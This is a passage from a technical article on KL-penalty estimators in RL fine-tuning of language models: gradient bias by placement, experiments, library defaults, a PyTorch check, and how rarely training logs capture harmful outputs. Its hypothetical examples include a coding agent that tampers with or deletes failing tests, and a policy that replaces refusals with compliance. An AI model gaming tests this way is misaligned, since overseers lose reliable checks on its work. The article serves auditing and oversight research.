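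**k2 in the loss** has the coefficient −ln r, by the chain rule. k1 in the reward has the same coefficient, so the gradient is right even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL.

**k3 in the loss** has the coefficient 1 − r. The 1 averages zero, and the rest is

−Σ_y π(y) · [π_ref(y)/π(y)] · ∇ln π(y) = −Σ_y π_ref(y) · ∇ln π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

which is the gradient of the forward KL. (Tang and Munos call this direction the reverse KL.)

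**k3 in the reward** has the coefficient r − 1 − ln r. The −ln r term gives the reverse-KL gradient, and the r term gives the negative of the forward-KL gradient. The optimiser therefore lowers the reverse KL and raises the forward KL.

The earlier "yes" and "no" example shows how much these differences matter. The reference gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The last column of the table is the average gradient with respect to the policy's raw score for "yes". A positive number means the optimiser will lower that score, which moves the policy back towards the reference.

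| Placement | Coefficient | What the average gradient belongs to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −ln r | reverse KL | 0.198 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | nothing | 0 |
| k2 in the reward | ½(ln r)² | mean of k2 minus reverse KL | −0.101 |
| k2 in the loss | −ln r | reverse KL | 0.198 |
| k3 in the reward | r − 1 − ln r | reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.202 |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − r | forward KL | 0.400 |

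With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the probability of "yes" above 0.9, further from the reference. This happens because k3 can't be negative, the same property that made it attractive for measurement. The policy writes "no" less often than the reference does, so a correct penalty has to raise the reward for "no". k1 does this, because its value for "no" is −1.61 and subtracting a negative number raises the reward. k3 is 2.39 for "no" and 0.14 for "yes", so it penalizes "no" 17 times as much. The pressure also never stops, because as "no" disappears, the forward KL grows without limit while the reverse KL doesn't, so the reverse KL minus the forward KL can fall forever.

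The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a formula with the KL penalty in the reward, introduces the three estimators, and then repeats a recommendation to use k2 because k3 has a biased gradient. But the Tang and Munos result it cites is about adding the penalty to the loss. A reader who put k2 into the reward formula would get the −0.101 in the table.

When the policy is close to the reference, k3 in the loss gives a coefficient, 1 − r, that is close to the correct coefficient, −ln r. For tokens A and B from the last section, where r is 0.9 and 1.1, 1 − r is 0.1 and −0.1, and −ln r is 0.105 and −0.095. The difference becomes large when r is far from 1. As r approaches zero, 1 − r never exceeds 1, but −ln r keeps growing. When r is very large, 1 − r is much larger in magnitude than −ln r.

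Tang and Munos call the regularising effect of k3 in the loss "completely incidental". It comes entirely from the control variate r − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. Multiplying that control variate by λ makes the gradient λ times the forward-KL gradient. Using Amini and colleagues' estimator with a fitted λ in the loss would therefore change the strength of the penalty without changing β, and λ = 0 would remove the penalty.

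The exact next-token KL avoids the problem for a single token. Its formula explicitly weights each term by π(v), so automatic differentiation computes both parts of the gradient. Over a full completion, however, token-by-token losses still leave out how early tokens influence later ones.

### Tang and Munos's experiments

Tang and Munos tested the loss placements on a policy that makes one choice among 100 outcomes, few enough to compute the exact gradient. They drew the reference's scores from a normal distribution and added a second set of random numbers to get the policy's scores. As they used more samples per estimate, the error of the correct gradient estimator kept shrinking, while the errors from using k1 and k3 in the loss levelled off much higher.

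Tang and Munos then minimised the penalty alone, with four samples per step. The correct gradient reduced the KL as expected, and k3 in the loss reduced it more slowly. With k1 in the loss, the KL rose. They attribute this to random drift, which makes sense because that gradient is only noise.

The test closest to real training gave each outcome a random reward and started the policy at the reference. For a given β, this problem has a known best policy, so the distance to it can be measured. With the correct gradient, the policy approached the best one, and got closer with 16 or 64 samples per step than with four. With k3 in the loss, the policy converged instead to the one that is best under a forward-KL penalty, which is some distance away, and more samples didn't help.

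How much of this carries over to language models depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the known answer. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves of reward against KL. At every β, k1 in the loss had the highest KL for a given reward. Tang and Munos suspect that the curves were similar because the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of the KL were nearly equal, and that results might differ in a long reasoning run.

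Their other experiment started with the models far apart. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the KL between them as the only objective. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

### Shah and colleagues' training runs

Shah and colleagues trained full-sized models with k1 or k3 added to either the reward or the loss, testing all four combinations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They sampled five completions per prompt from the current policy and used the average reward of the other four as the baseline for each completion.

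| Placement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | stable | stable |
| k1 in the loss | unstable at some β | unstable at every β except 0.1 |
| k3 in the reward | partial or complete collapse at every β | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | stable | stable |

The k1-in-loss runs are a good test of the theory, because a penalty with no average effect should perform like no penalty at all. The stable Qwen runs did. The others suggest that the noise isn't harmless, particularly for Llama. (The paper contradicts itself on one run. A caption lists Qwen at β = 0.1 as unstable, and the text lists it as stable.)

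Shah and colleagues compared the two stable placements by testing the trained models' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss, by an average of 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on the science questions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50% to 53% correct would count as 6%.

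Llama showed the opposite pattern, gaining more on mathematics (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). Putting k1 in the reward was better for both models on both kinds of task.

The bias also may not have caused the gap. Both placements did better with a smaller β, so a penalty that restrains the policy less will tend to score higher. The same β doesn't make the two penalties equally strong. In the "yes" and "no" example, k3 in the loss pulls about twice as hard as k1 in the reward. Shah and colleagues found lower forward KL in the k3 runs and lower entropy (less varied choices) in the k1 runs, but they say that neither explains the difference in accuracy. A comparison at equal reverse KL would be more informative. Tang and Munos plotted that comparison, and their curves showed little difference.

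A further experiment makes the bias explanation more plausible. If the code puts the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, it gets both parts of the gradient. For k3, the two coefficients add up to

(r − 1 − ln r) + (1 − r) = −ln r

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way at β = 0.1 for 150 steps, once with k1 and once with k3. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone. Using k1 in the reward alone was still best on mathematics, while using k3 in both places was best on the science questions. So k3 did well once the gradient was complete, although it had collapsed in the reward alone and lagged in the loss alone. These results cover only one model at one β.

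None of these results shows that a correct KL penalty improves accuracy over using no penalty. The run without a penalty did best on a code-reasoning task in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had to predict a program's output from its inputs, or its inputs from its output.

The situation is different when the optimiser works on samples from an outdated policy. This happens in asynchronous training, common in large runs, where some machines keep generating completions while others update the weights. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. The level is roughly how many updates the generating policy may lag behind. They used a β of 0.005 and trained for up to 350 steps.

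Training was unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. Putting k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it. The same pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a level of 10, and k1 in the reward again gave the more accurate model. All four placements have biased gradients on old samples, so theory alone would not have predicted that two of them would work. For an engineer running asynchronous training, knowing which two work is probably the most useful finding in the paper, although regular resets of the reference can also close the gap between runs with and without a penalty.

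### Repairing k3 with an importance ratio

There is a simple way to keep k3 in the loss and still get the reverse-KL gradient. Let π_old be the policy that wrote the tokens, with its probabilities stored as fixed numbers, and multiply k3 by the importance ratio w = π/π_old before differentiating. Since ∇w = w · ∇ln π, the product rule gives

∇(w · k3) = w · (r − 1 − ln r) · ∇ln π + w · (1 − r) · ∇ln π = w · (−ln r) · ∇ln π

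On fresh samples w equals 1, so multiplying by it doesn't change the penalty's value. It does change the gradient, because w still depends on the weights, and this dependence supplies the part of the gradient that automatic differentiation would otherwise miss. On older samples, w also corrects for the change in how often the policy would write each token.

A programmer could easily undo the fix by accident. If the code detaches w, or omits it because it is always 1 on fresh samples, the average gradient is again that of the forward KL.

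In late 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adopted the repair, multiplying k3 by the importance ratio, and stated that this makes the gradient unbiased. The stated reason for the change is to keep training stable. When the policy gives a token far less probability than the reference does, the gradient of plain k3 puts an unbounded weight on making that token more likely. DeepSeek found that the resulting noisy updates accumulate and degrade later samples.

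In the refusal example, if the policy has cut the probability of "Sorry" from 0.5 to 0.001, the coefficient on a sampled "Sorry" is −499 with plain k3 and −6.2 with the repair. With plain k3, one such token could outweigh the rest of the batch. DeepSeek's account of the change includes no comparison run, so the size of the benefit is unknown. DeepSeek also reports that models can do better on mathematics with a weak KL penalty or none.

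Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the same correction from theory. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, they derive the weight that each kind of KL penalty needs when the samples come from an older policy, and point out that GRPO's penalty lacks it. They also show that k3 corresponds to the unnormalised KL, which extends the divergence to sets of weights that need not add up to 1.

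k2 in the loss is an alternative that needs no ratio on fresh samples. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses it for language models that don't write strictly from left to right. The paper works with scores for whole completions, and k3 contains an exponential of the difference between two such scores, which can become enormous. k2 only squares the difference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes a hybrid called k3+, which reports the value of k3 but passes back the gradient of k2, so that the logged penalty has the right average too.

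On older samples, k2 is also biased, though according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* it is generally less biased than k1 or k3. The importance ratio can correct this bias, but with k2 the code has to detach the ratio. If the ratio is left attached, k2 gives the wrong gradient, which in the "yes" and "no" example falls from 0.198 to 0.097.

### The case for leaving k3 in the loss

The strongest evidence for using k3 in the loss comes from training runs. It trained stably in all the settings that Shah and colleagues tried, including asynchronous ones where runs without a penalty failed. In Tang and Munos's MATH runs, it gave about the same trade-off between reward and reverse KL as the correct gradient. Without a reward, the forward and reverse KL also have the same minimum, at the reference policy.

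Some developers might prefer the forward KL because it can push much harder to restore a behaviour that training has nearly erased. In the refusal example, the average pull on the raw score of "Sorry" towards the reference is 0.499 under the forward KL and 0.007 under the reverse KL, a difference of about 70 times. However, almost all of the forward KL's pull comes from the one draw in a thousand that produces "Sorry", with the coefficient of −499 that DeepSeek was trying to remove.

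Tang and Munos regard the implementation as a bug. They note that Zhang and colleagues also identify the forward KL behind k3 but treat the divergence as a design choice. For an auditor, it matters whether the developers know which divergence they are penalizing. A team that knows it is using the forward KL can tune β for it, but one that believes it is controlling the reverse KL will misjudge what β does, and the error will grow with the distance from the reference. The coefficient of k3 in the loss also never exceeds 1, however much more probable training has made an output, which limits how strongly the penalty can push against such outputs.

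### Library defaults

The most popular libraries differ in where they put the penalty, and some omit it by default. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, in a copy from June 2026, gives β = 0.0 as the default for GRPO, and an older version states that the KL term is not used at that setting. TRL's GRPO trainer therefore applies no KL penalty by default, even though the documentation includes one in the formula for the objective. The documentation's example of a DeepSeek-R1-style run sets β to 0.001.

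TRL also offers DeepSeek's fix as an option, `use_bias_correction_kl=True`. The library's *Paper Index*, which lists settings for reproducing published methods, enables this option and sets β to 0.001. That value comes from *DeepSeek-R1* because the paper being reproduced doesn't give one.

In the documentation for version 0.4.0 of verl, the open-source library that Shah and colleagues used for their MATH runs, the KL loss is off by default, and users are told to turn it on for GRPO. Its default coefficient is 0.001, and switching it on removes the penalty from the reward. A further setting, `kl_loss_type`, selects the estimator:

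| `kl_loss_type` | Formula in the loss | Average gradient on fresh samples, for one token |
|---|---|---|
| `kl` | k1 | zero |
| `abs` | absolute value of ln r | twice that of the total variation distance |
| `mse` | k2 | reverse KL |
| `low_var_kl` | k3 | forward KL |
| `full` | exact sum over the vocabulary | that of the exact KL |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. The gradients in the table follow from the formulas, but installed versions may behave differently.

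The first row is the dangerous one because a configuration with the KL loss switched on, a coefficient of 0.001 and the type `kl` looks like a regularised run, but the penalty has no average effect on fresh samples. The problem is easier to miss because `kl` is the right choice in the reward. To get k1 in the reward in verl, Shah and colleagues recommend `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` with `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`.

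For OpenRLHF, they recommend the `k1` estimator with `use_kl_loss` unset. For SkyRL, they recommend `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` and `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`. A fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss.

### Telling the cases apart in code

The logged KL curve can't show whether the code adds the penalty to the reward or to the loss, because k1 and k3 have the same average value in either place. Tracing the code from the KL estimate to the weight update shows which it does.

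1. Read the β that the run actually used, including any command-line overrides. If it is zero, the rest doesn't matter.
2. Find the variable that holds the KL estimate and see where it goes. If the code subtracts it from the rewards or the advantages, the penalty is in the reward. If the code adds it to the policy loss, it is in the loss.
3. Identify the formula. k1 belongs in the reward. In the loss, k2 gives the reverse KL on fresh samples, and plain k3 gives the forward KL.
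4. If an importance ratio multiplies the estimate, check whether it is still attached to the weights. k3 needs an attached ratio and k2 a detached one.

A penalty in the reward needs one more check, because whatever the code does to rewards, it also does to the penalty. Suppose GRPO code subtracts a completion's total penalty from its reward before dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all four answers to an arithmetic question are correct, the only differences within the group come from the penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales these differences to the usual size of an advantage. This cancels β, so a tiny β has the same effect on that group as a large one.

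A small test settles most doubts about the gradient. It uses the "yes" and "no" example, with the policy's own probabilities as exact weights in place of sampling:

```python
import torch

ref = torch.tensor([0.5, 0.5])
logits = torch.tensor([0.9, 0.1]).log().requires_grad_()

logp = logits.log_softmax(0)
old = logp.detach()              # stored when the tokens were drawn
d = ref.log() - logp
k = d.exp() - 1 - d              # put the trainer's own estimate here

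# Keep the line that matches the trainer:
loss = (old.exp() * k).sum()                           # in the loss
# loss = (old.exp() * k.detach() * logp).sum()         # in the reward
# loss = (old.exp() * (logp - old).exp() * k).sum()    # in the loss, with w

loss.backward()
print(logits.grad[0])            # 0.400 for k3 in the loss
```

| Result | Placement |
|---|---|
| 0.198 | k1 in the reward, k2 in the loss, or k3 in the loss with an attached ratio |
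| 0, or a rounding error | k1 in the loss |
| 0.400 | k3 in the loss, with no ratio or a detached one |
| 0.144 | k3 in the loss with π_ref/π inverted |
| 0.097 | k2 in the loss with an attached ratio |
| −0.101 | k2 in the reward |
| −0.202 | k3 in the reward |

A negative result means that the penalty is pushing the policy away from the reference, and raising β will make it push harder.

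## From tokens to whole completions

The gradients so far are for a single choice, such as "yes" or "no". A completion is a long series of choices, each of which depends on the tokens before it. A penalty with the right gradient for one token can therefore have the wrong gradient for a whole completion.

### The chain rule

A completion's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Averaging that sum over the policy's completions gives the chain rule for the KL divergence:

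KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ Σ_t KL( π(· | y_<t) ‖ π_ref(· | y_<t) ) ]

E_{y∼π} means the average over completions sampled from the policy, and each term in the sum is the exact next-token KL at one position. The policy can reduce the total by moving closer to the reference at the positions it reaches, or by reaching different positions.

Suppose a coding agent starts by opening either the source file or the test file, and the policy and the reference model each choose either file half the time. After the source file, the two models behave identically. After the test file, the policy has learned to tamper with the tests, and the rest of its completion diverges from the reference by 5 nats on average. The KL over whole completions is 0 + 0.5 · 5 = 2.5 nats.

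The models assign the same probabilities at the first position, so a per-token loss only reduces the 5 nats that come later. Opening the test file less often would also reduce the total. The full gradient with respect to the raw score for "test file" is therefore 5 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 1.25, while the per-token loss gives 0.

If the reward kept the later behaviour fixed, minimising the full KL would cut the chance of opening the test file from 50% to 0.7%. The KL would fall to 0.69 nats, although the first token's distribution would be much further from the reference. So a correct penalty on completions can move a harmless-looking token's probability away from the reference because of what tends to follow that token.

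### The full-sequence gradient

Let ℓ_t be the log-ratio of the token at position t, and g_t the gradient of its log-probability under the policy. Tang and Munos treat the whole completion as one choice, which gives the gradient estimate

(Σ_t ℓ_t) · (Σ_t g_t)

This multiplies every token's gradient by the log-ratio of the entire completion. Nearly half of the resulting products are pure noise. By the time the software draws token t, the log-ratios of earlier tokens are already fixed, and g_t averages zero over the possible choices of token t. Dropping those products leaves the cumulative form:

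Σ_t (Σ_{s≥t} ℓ_s) · g_t

Each token's gradient term g_t is now weighted by the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) contrasts this with the token-level version, Σ_t ℓ_t · g_t, which weights each term only by that token's own log-ratio. Using k2 in a per-token loss produces the token-level version. This is a partial gradient because it omits the policy's influence on the text before each position.

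The missing part can matter in practice. When Tang and Munos trained a small model to imitate a larger one, the full-sequence gradient reduced the KL faster than the best per-token loss. The cumulative form reduced it faster still, as did subtracting the average log-ratio of the other completions in the batch. This was a favourable test, since the models started far apart and the KL was the only objective. The full gradient is also noisier, because the coefficient on an early token can contain thousands of later log-ratios. Tang and Munos point out that a useful baseline for each position is hard to find, which limits how much further the noise in the cumulative form can fall.

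### What k3 summed over tokens optimises

Plain k3 in a per-token loss has a further problem. At each position its average gradient is that of the forward KL, so over a completion it averages

E_{y∼π} [ Σ_t ∇KL( π_ref(· | y_<t) ‖ π(· | y_<t) ) ]

The chain rule for the forward KL has the same terms, but it averages them over text that the reference generates, while the k3 loss averages them over text that the policy generates. If the policy has almost stopped beginning its answers with "Sorry", the k3 loss puts almost no weight on what it would generate after "Sorry". The forward KL over completions would weight those positions by how often the reference reaches them. Tang and Munos conclude that the k3 loss does not give even a partial gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence.

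The average k3 update is not the gradient of any function, so it cannot be the gradient of a newly defined divergence either. If it were a gradient, a small change in one score would affect the update to a second score exactly as much as the same change in the second would affect the update to the first. In a two-token answer, changing the first token's score changes how often the policy reaches a given second position, and therefore the average update there, but changing a score at the second position has no effect on the update at the first. The same argument applies to k2 in a per-token loss, although k2 does supply part of the reverse-KL gradient.

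The k3 update is still zero when the policy equals the reference, and it still pulls the policy back toward the reference at the positions the policy visits. But the optimiser is not minimising any overall quantity, so a developer cannot interpret β as the penalty per nat of divergence between completions.

### Sum, per-token loss and length average

Training code combines the token penalties in one of three main ways:

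- PPO-style code subtracts the log-ratios from the reward. If it doesn't discount later rewards, this gives the full gradient, because each token's return includes every later penalty.
- A per-token loss adds each token's estimate to the loss and differentiates it. Later tokens have no effect on the coefficient of an earlier one.
- GRPO also uses a per-token loss, but averages it over the completion's length. The objective that Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, give as standard has this form, with k3 at each token.

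If one decisive token in a 4,000-token completion has a log-ratio of 10 and the others have zero, the log-ratios sum to 10 and average 0.0025. With DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, the penalty is 0.4 if the log-ratios are summed and 0.0001 if they are averaged. When a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the summed penalty is a serious deduction, but the averaged one is negligible.

For GRPO, though, this comparison exaggerates the dilution. GRPO also divides the reward term by 4,000, so length doesn't change the size of the penalty relative to the reward at the decisive token. But a per-token loss still puts no pressure on the tokens that led up to the decisive one, and k3's coefficient still never exceeds 1. The next table shows how much each penalty effectively subtracts from a token's advantage, before any division by length.

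| Penalty | Decisive token | Each earlier token | Each later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, cumulative form | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| k2 in a per-token loss | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in a per-token loss, including GRPO's | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

For comparison, the correct completion in the earlier arithmetic example had a GRPO advantage of 1.73.

GRPO averages over each completion's length, so a token has less weight in a long completion than in a short one. A decisive token in a 4,000-token answer contributes a fortieth as much to the update as the same token in a 100-token answer. *SmartThinker* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO that divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead. In a group with one completion of 4,000 tokens and seven of 1,000, GRPO gives each token in the long completion a weight of 1/32,000 and each token in a short one 1/8,000. The variant gives every token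 a weight of 1/11,000.

### k3 on a whole completion

Trying to avoid the partial gradient by applying k3 to the completion as a single choice can produce very large coefficients and logged values. The ratio r is then the product of all the token ratios, so small differences multiply. If the reference's log-probability is higher by 0.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, r is e^10, or about 22,000. This completion's coefficient in the loss would be about −22,000 with k3 and −10 with k2. Correcting k3 with an importance ratio would make its coefficient −10 on fresh samples, but the logged value would still be about 22,000.

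*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* shows what can happen in training. A diffusion language model fills in the tokens of a masked completion over several steps, so the paper estimates a lower bound on the log-probability of the whole completion and uses that bound in the KL penalty. It compares the three estimators in the loss on Sudoku puzzles:

| Estimator | Reward | KL estimate and gradient |
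|---|---|---|
| k1 | rose at first, then collapsed to zero | the estimate fell below zero and the gradient kept growing |
| k2 | rose steadily to the highest level | both stayed stable |
| k3 | stayed low | both had rare, extreme spikes |

The k3 result is expected given the exponential in k3, but it is probably worse here than it would be for an ordinary language model, which can compute the log-probability exactly. The training runs estimated each bound from only two random samples, and an error of 3 nats in the exponent multiplies r by 20. The estimated bound can't be the only cause, though, because k3 was also very noisy in Amini and colleagues' GPT-2 test, which used exact probabilities.

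The paper's main text gives k3 with the correct ratio, but its appendix inverts the ratio. An auditor couldn't tell whether the spikes come from completions that training has made less likely or more likely without knowing which version the code used.

### Adding future KL to GRPO

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* puts the cumulative gradient into GRPO by changing the advantage of each token:

A_{i,t} = A_i − β · Σ_{s≥t} ℓ_{i,s}

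A_i is the group-normalised advantage of completion i. Ordinary GRPO gives this same advantage to every token in the completion. Suppose the decisive token in the 4,000-token example is at position 3,000. At β = 0.04, the advantage falls by 0.4 for each of the first 3,000 tokens and stays the same for the last 1,000. The method needs about ten extra lines of code and no extra passes through either model. The importance ratio that corrects the advantage for slightly outdated samples also corrects the penalty.

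The code must add this term after normalisation. If it subtracts a completion's total KL from the reward before normalising, every token again gets the same advantage, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales the penalty. For a right-or-wrong reward with pass rate p, the standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)) when the penalty is small. The division doubles the penalty on a prompt that the policy solves half the time and multiplies it by about 10 on one that it solves 99% of the time.

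In the paper's experiments, putting the KL in the reward made training collapse for all three Qwen3 models. Training was stable when Shah and colleagues put k1 in the reward, but they only subtracted a baseline, so the normalisation in the paper's experiments may explain the difference.

The table shows average pass@16 over six mathematics benchmarks. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct.

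| Model | GRPO without KL | KL in the loss | Future KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

Future KL did best on all six benchmarks for the largest model, but the ordinary loss had the better average at 4 billion parameters. The paper gives a β of 0.01 for Future KL but gives none for the baselines, so it is unclear how closely the penalties matched in strength. The reported standard deviations come from resampling answers and don't show how much a second training run would differ. Future KL looks promising, but these results don't establish that it is better in general.

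The paper uses k1 for the future term because k1 can be negative. A sum of future k3 values can only count against a token, and it tends to be largest for early tokens in long completions. Subtracting a baseline should in principle help, but in a test on the smallest model, a simple baseline computed from the batch's average KL cut pass@16 on the MATH500 benchmark from 84.8% to 68.3%. The paper suggests that this baseline was too coarse.

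### Harms decided by one token or by many

None of these experiments measured harmful outputs, so the choice of penalty for a particular kind of harm has to be based on the formulas. Two acquired outputs illustrate the difference. Each is 4,000 tokens long and about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, so its total log-ratio is 10.

In the first completion, the policy writes "Sure" where the reference would almost always write "Sorry", and the two models assign the same probabilities to every later token. The single token "Sure" has a log-ratio of 10. In the second completion, the word choice gradually slants the medical advice. A hundred tokens have a log-ratio of 0.1 each, so no single token is unusual.

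The table adds up the coefficients that each penalty puts on the tokens with a nonzero log-ratio when the trainer samples one of these completions. The figures are multiples of β.

| Penalty | One token | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| k3 in a per-token loss | 1 | 9.5 |
| k2 in a per-token loss | 10 | 10 |
| k1, cumulative form | 10 | 505 |

When a single token decides the harm, k2 in a per-token loss and k3 with an attached importance ratio both work well. Each puts the full log-ratio on that token and adds no noise from the rest of the completion. Plain k3 works poorly because its coefficient cannot exceed 1. If the harm depends on an earlier choice that looks harmless, as with the agent that opens the test file, the cumulative form is better because it also discourages that earlier choice.

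For a harm spread over many tokens, the cumulative form is clearly preferable. It penalises the first slanted word for the departures of the 99 that follow, while a per-token loss counts only each word's own small departure. Future-KL regularisation applies the cumulative form in GRPO, and putting k1 in the reward applies it in PPO.

The two harms also look different in the logs. These are the readings for a single completion of each kind:

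| Logged quantity | One token | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of k1 | 10 | 10 |
| Average of k1 per token | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Sum of token-level k3 | 9.0 | 0.48 |
| Average of token-level k3 | 0.0023 | 0.00012 |
| Largest token log-ratio | 10 | 0.1 |

Although k1 and k3 have the same average, token-level k3 is close to zero for the slanted answer. An auditor looking for that kind of harm should rank completions by the sum of k1 over their tokens, and use the largest token log-ratio to find harms that depend on a single token.

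The sum is a weaker signal than the table suggests, because real completions have small differences at every position. If ordinary token log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1 and vary independently, their sum over a 4,000-token completion averages about 20, with a standard deviation of about 6. An extra 10 from either harm would be less than two standard deviations. The decisive token would still stand out, since its log-ratio of 10 is a hundred times the usual variation, but the slanted answer would be much harder to find. Both quantities should be logged as the largest value in each batch as well as the average, because a single reading of 10 adds only 0.01 to an average over 1,000 completions.

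## Whether a training run ever samples a rare output

The estimators produce values only for completions that the policy writes during the run, so the logs contain readings for the decisive token and the slanted answer only if the trainer samples those completions. Whether a harmful output reaches the logs depends mainly on its probability and on the number of completions in the run.

### The detection calculation

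If the policy writes an output with probability p, the chance that N independent completions all miss it is

(1 − p)^N

which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. An output with a probability of 1/N has about a 37% chance of never appearing.

The same formula shows how much a clean record is worth. After N completions without the output, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

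(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 is ln 20, or 2.996, rounded up. So if no program in a batch of 1,024 completions deletes a test, the policy could still delete tests about once in 340 attempts.

If a run never samples the output, we still can't tell how far below the bound p lies. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that when the probability is far below 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. To get true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ for a test on transformers of one, two and four layers, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. An output with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in that many inputs.

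The bound also assumes that someone would have recognised the output if it had been sampled. A trainer that only checks final answers against known ones could sample a harmful completion and record only whether its answer was right.

### An acquired output at one in 10,000

Suppose the coding model from earlier now deletes failing tests in one completion out of 10,000, while the reference does so in one out of 100 million. Suppose too that all other completions keep their relative proportions. The true KL is

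0.0001 · ln(10,000) + 0.9999 · ln(0.9999/0.99999999) = 0.00092 − 0.00010 = 0.00082 nats

A sampled deletion has a k1 of 9.2 and a k3 of 8.2. Any other completion has a k1 of −0.0001, because the policy gives it slightly less probability than the reference does, and a k3 of 5 × 10⁻⁹. Batches of 1,024 completions would give these averages:

| Deletions in the batch | Chance | Average k1 | Average k3 | Largest log-ratio |
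|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.3% | −0.0001 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.0001 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 0.0089 | 0.0080 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.0179 | 0.0160 | 9.2 |

No batch gives an estimate near the true KL of 0.00082. In nine batches out of ten, k1 is slightly negative and k3 is too low by a factor of more than 100,000. When a batch contains a deletion, both estimates are about ten times too high. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true KL would take about 1.3 million completions with k1 or a million with k3, enough to include a hundred or more deletions.

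Over 500 steps, the logged k1 curve would be a flat line just below zero with about 49 spikes. Most would reach 0.009, and two or three would be twice as high. A 50-step moving average would be roughly right, but it would contain only about five deletions, so it could easily be off by half.

That curve is much less noisy than a real one, because the two models in the example agree on everything else. In the last section, small differences at 4,000 positions gave a completion's log-ratio a standard deviation of about 6. The average over 1,024 such completions varies by about 0.19 nats from batch to batch. One deletion adds 0.009 nats, about a twentieth of that variation, so nobody would notice it on the curve.

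The figure of 49 spikes also assumes that the policy deletes tests at the final rate throughout the run. If the rate instead grows by the same factor at each step, from one in 100 million to one in 10,000 over the 500 steps, the run contains five or six deletions. Half of them fall in the last 38 steps.

### From one batch to a whole run

The settings table in the first section gives enough detail to calculate N for six runs. Public figures on ChatGPT allow a comparison with a deployed assistant, although the message counts are more than a year old. The United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to *OpenAI*, a Greek news report from reporter.gr, OpenAI's own count was more than 3 billion for about the same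 number of users.

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to an OpenAI figure reported by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). If each user still sends as many messages as in 2025, they send between 4.3 and 5.1 billion a day in total. The true figure may be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. The table uses a round 4 billion.

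| Run | Completions, N | 95% upper bound, 3/N | Outputs per 4 billion messages at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 256,000 | 1 in 85,000 | 47,000 |
| Leum-VL | 468,000 | 1 in 156,000 | 26,000 |
| Dicta-LM, up to the plateau | 512,000 | 1 in 171,000 | 23,000 |
| GSM8K run | 538,000 | 1 in 179,000 | 22,000 |
| General Reasoner run | 1.85 million | 1 in 620,000 | 6,500 |
| R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 1 in 1.8 million | 2,300 |

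None of these models handles ChatGPT's traffic, and the true number of harmful outputs could be zero in every row. But even R1-Zero, which sampled by far the most completions, could finish training without once sampling an output that an assistant with ChatGPT's traffic would produce 2,300 times a day.

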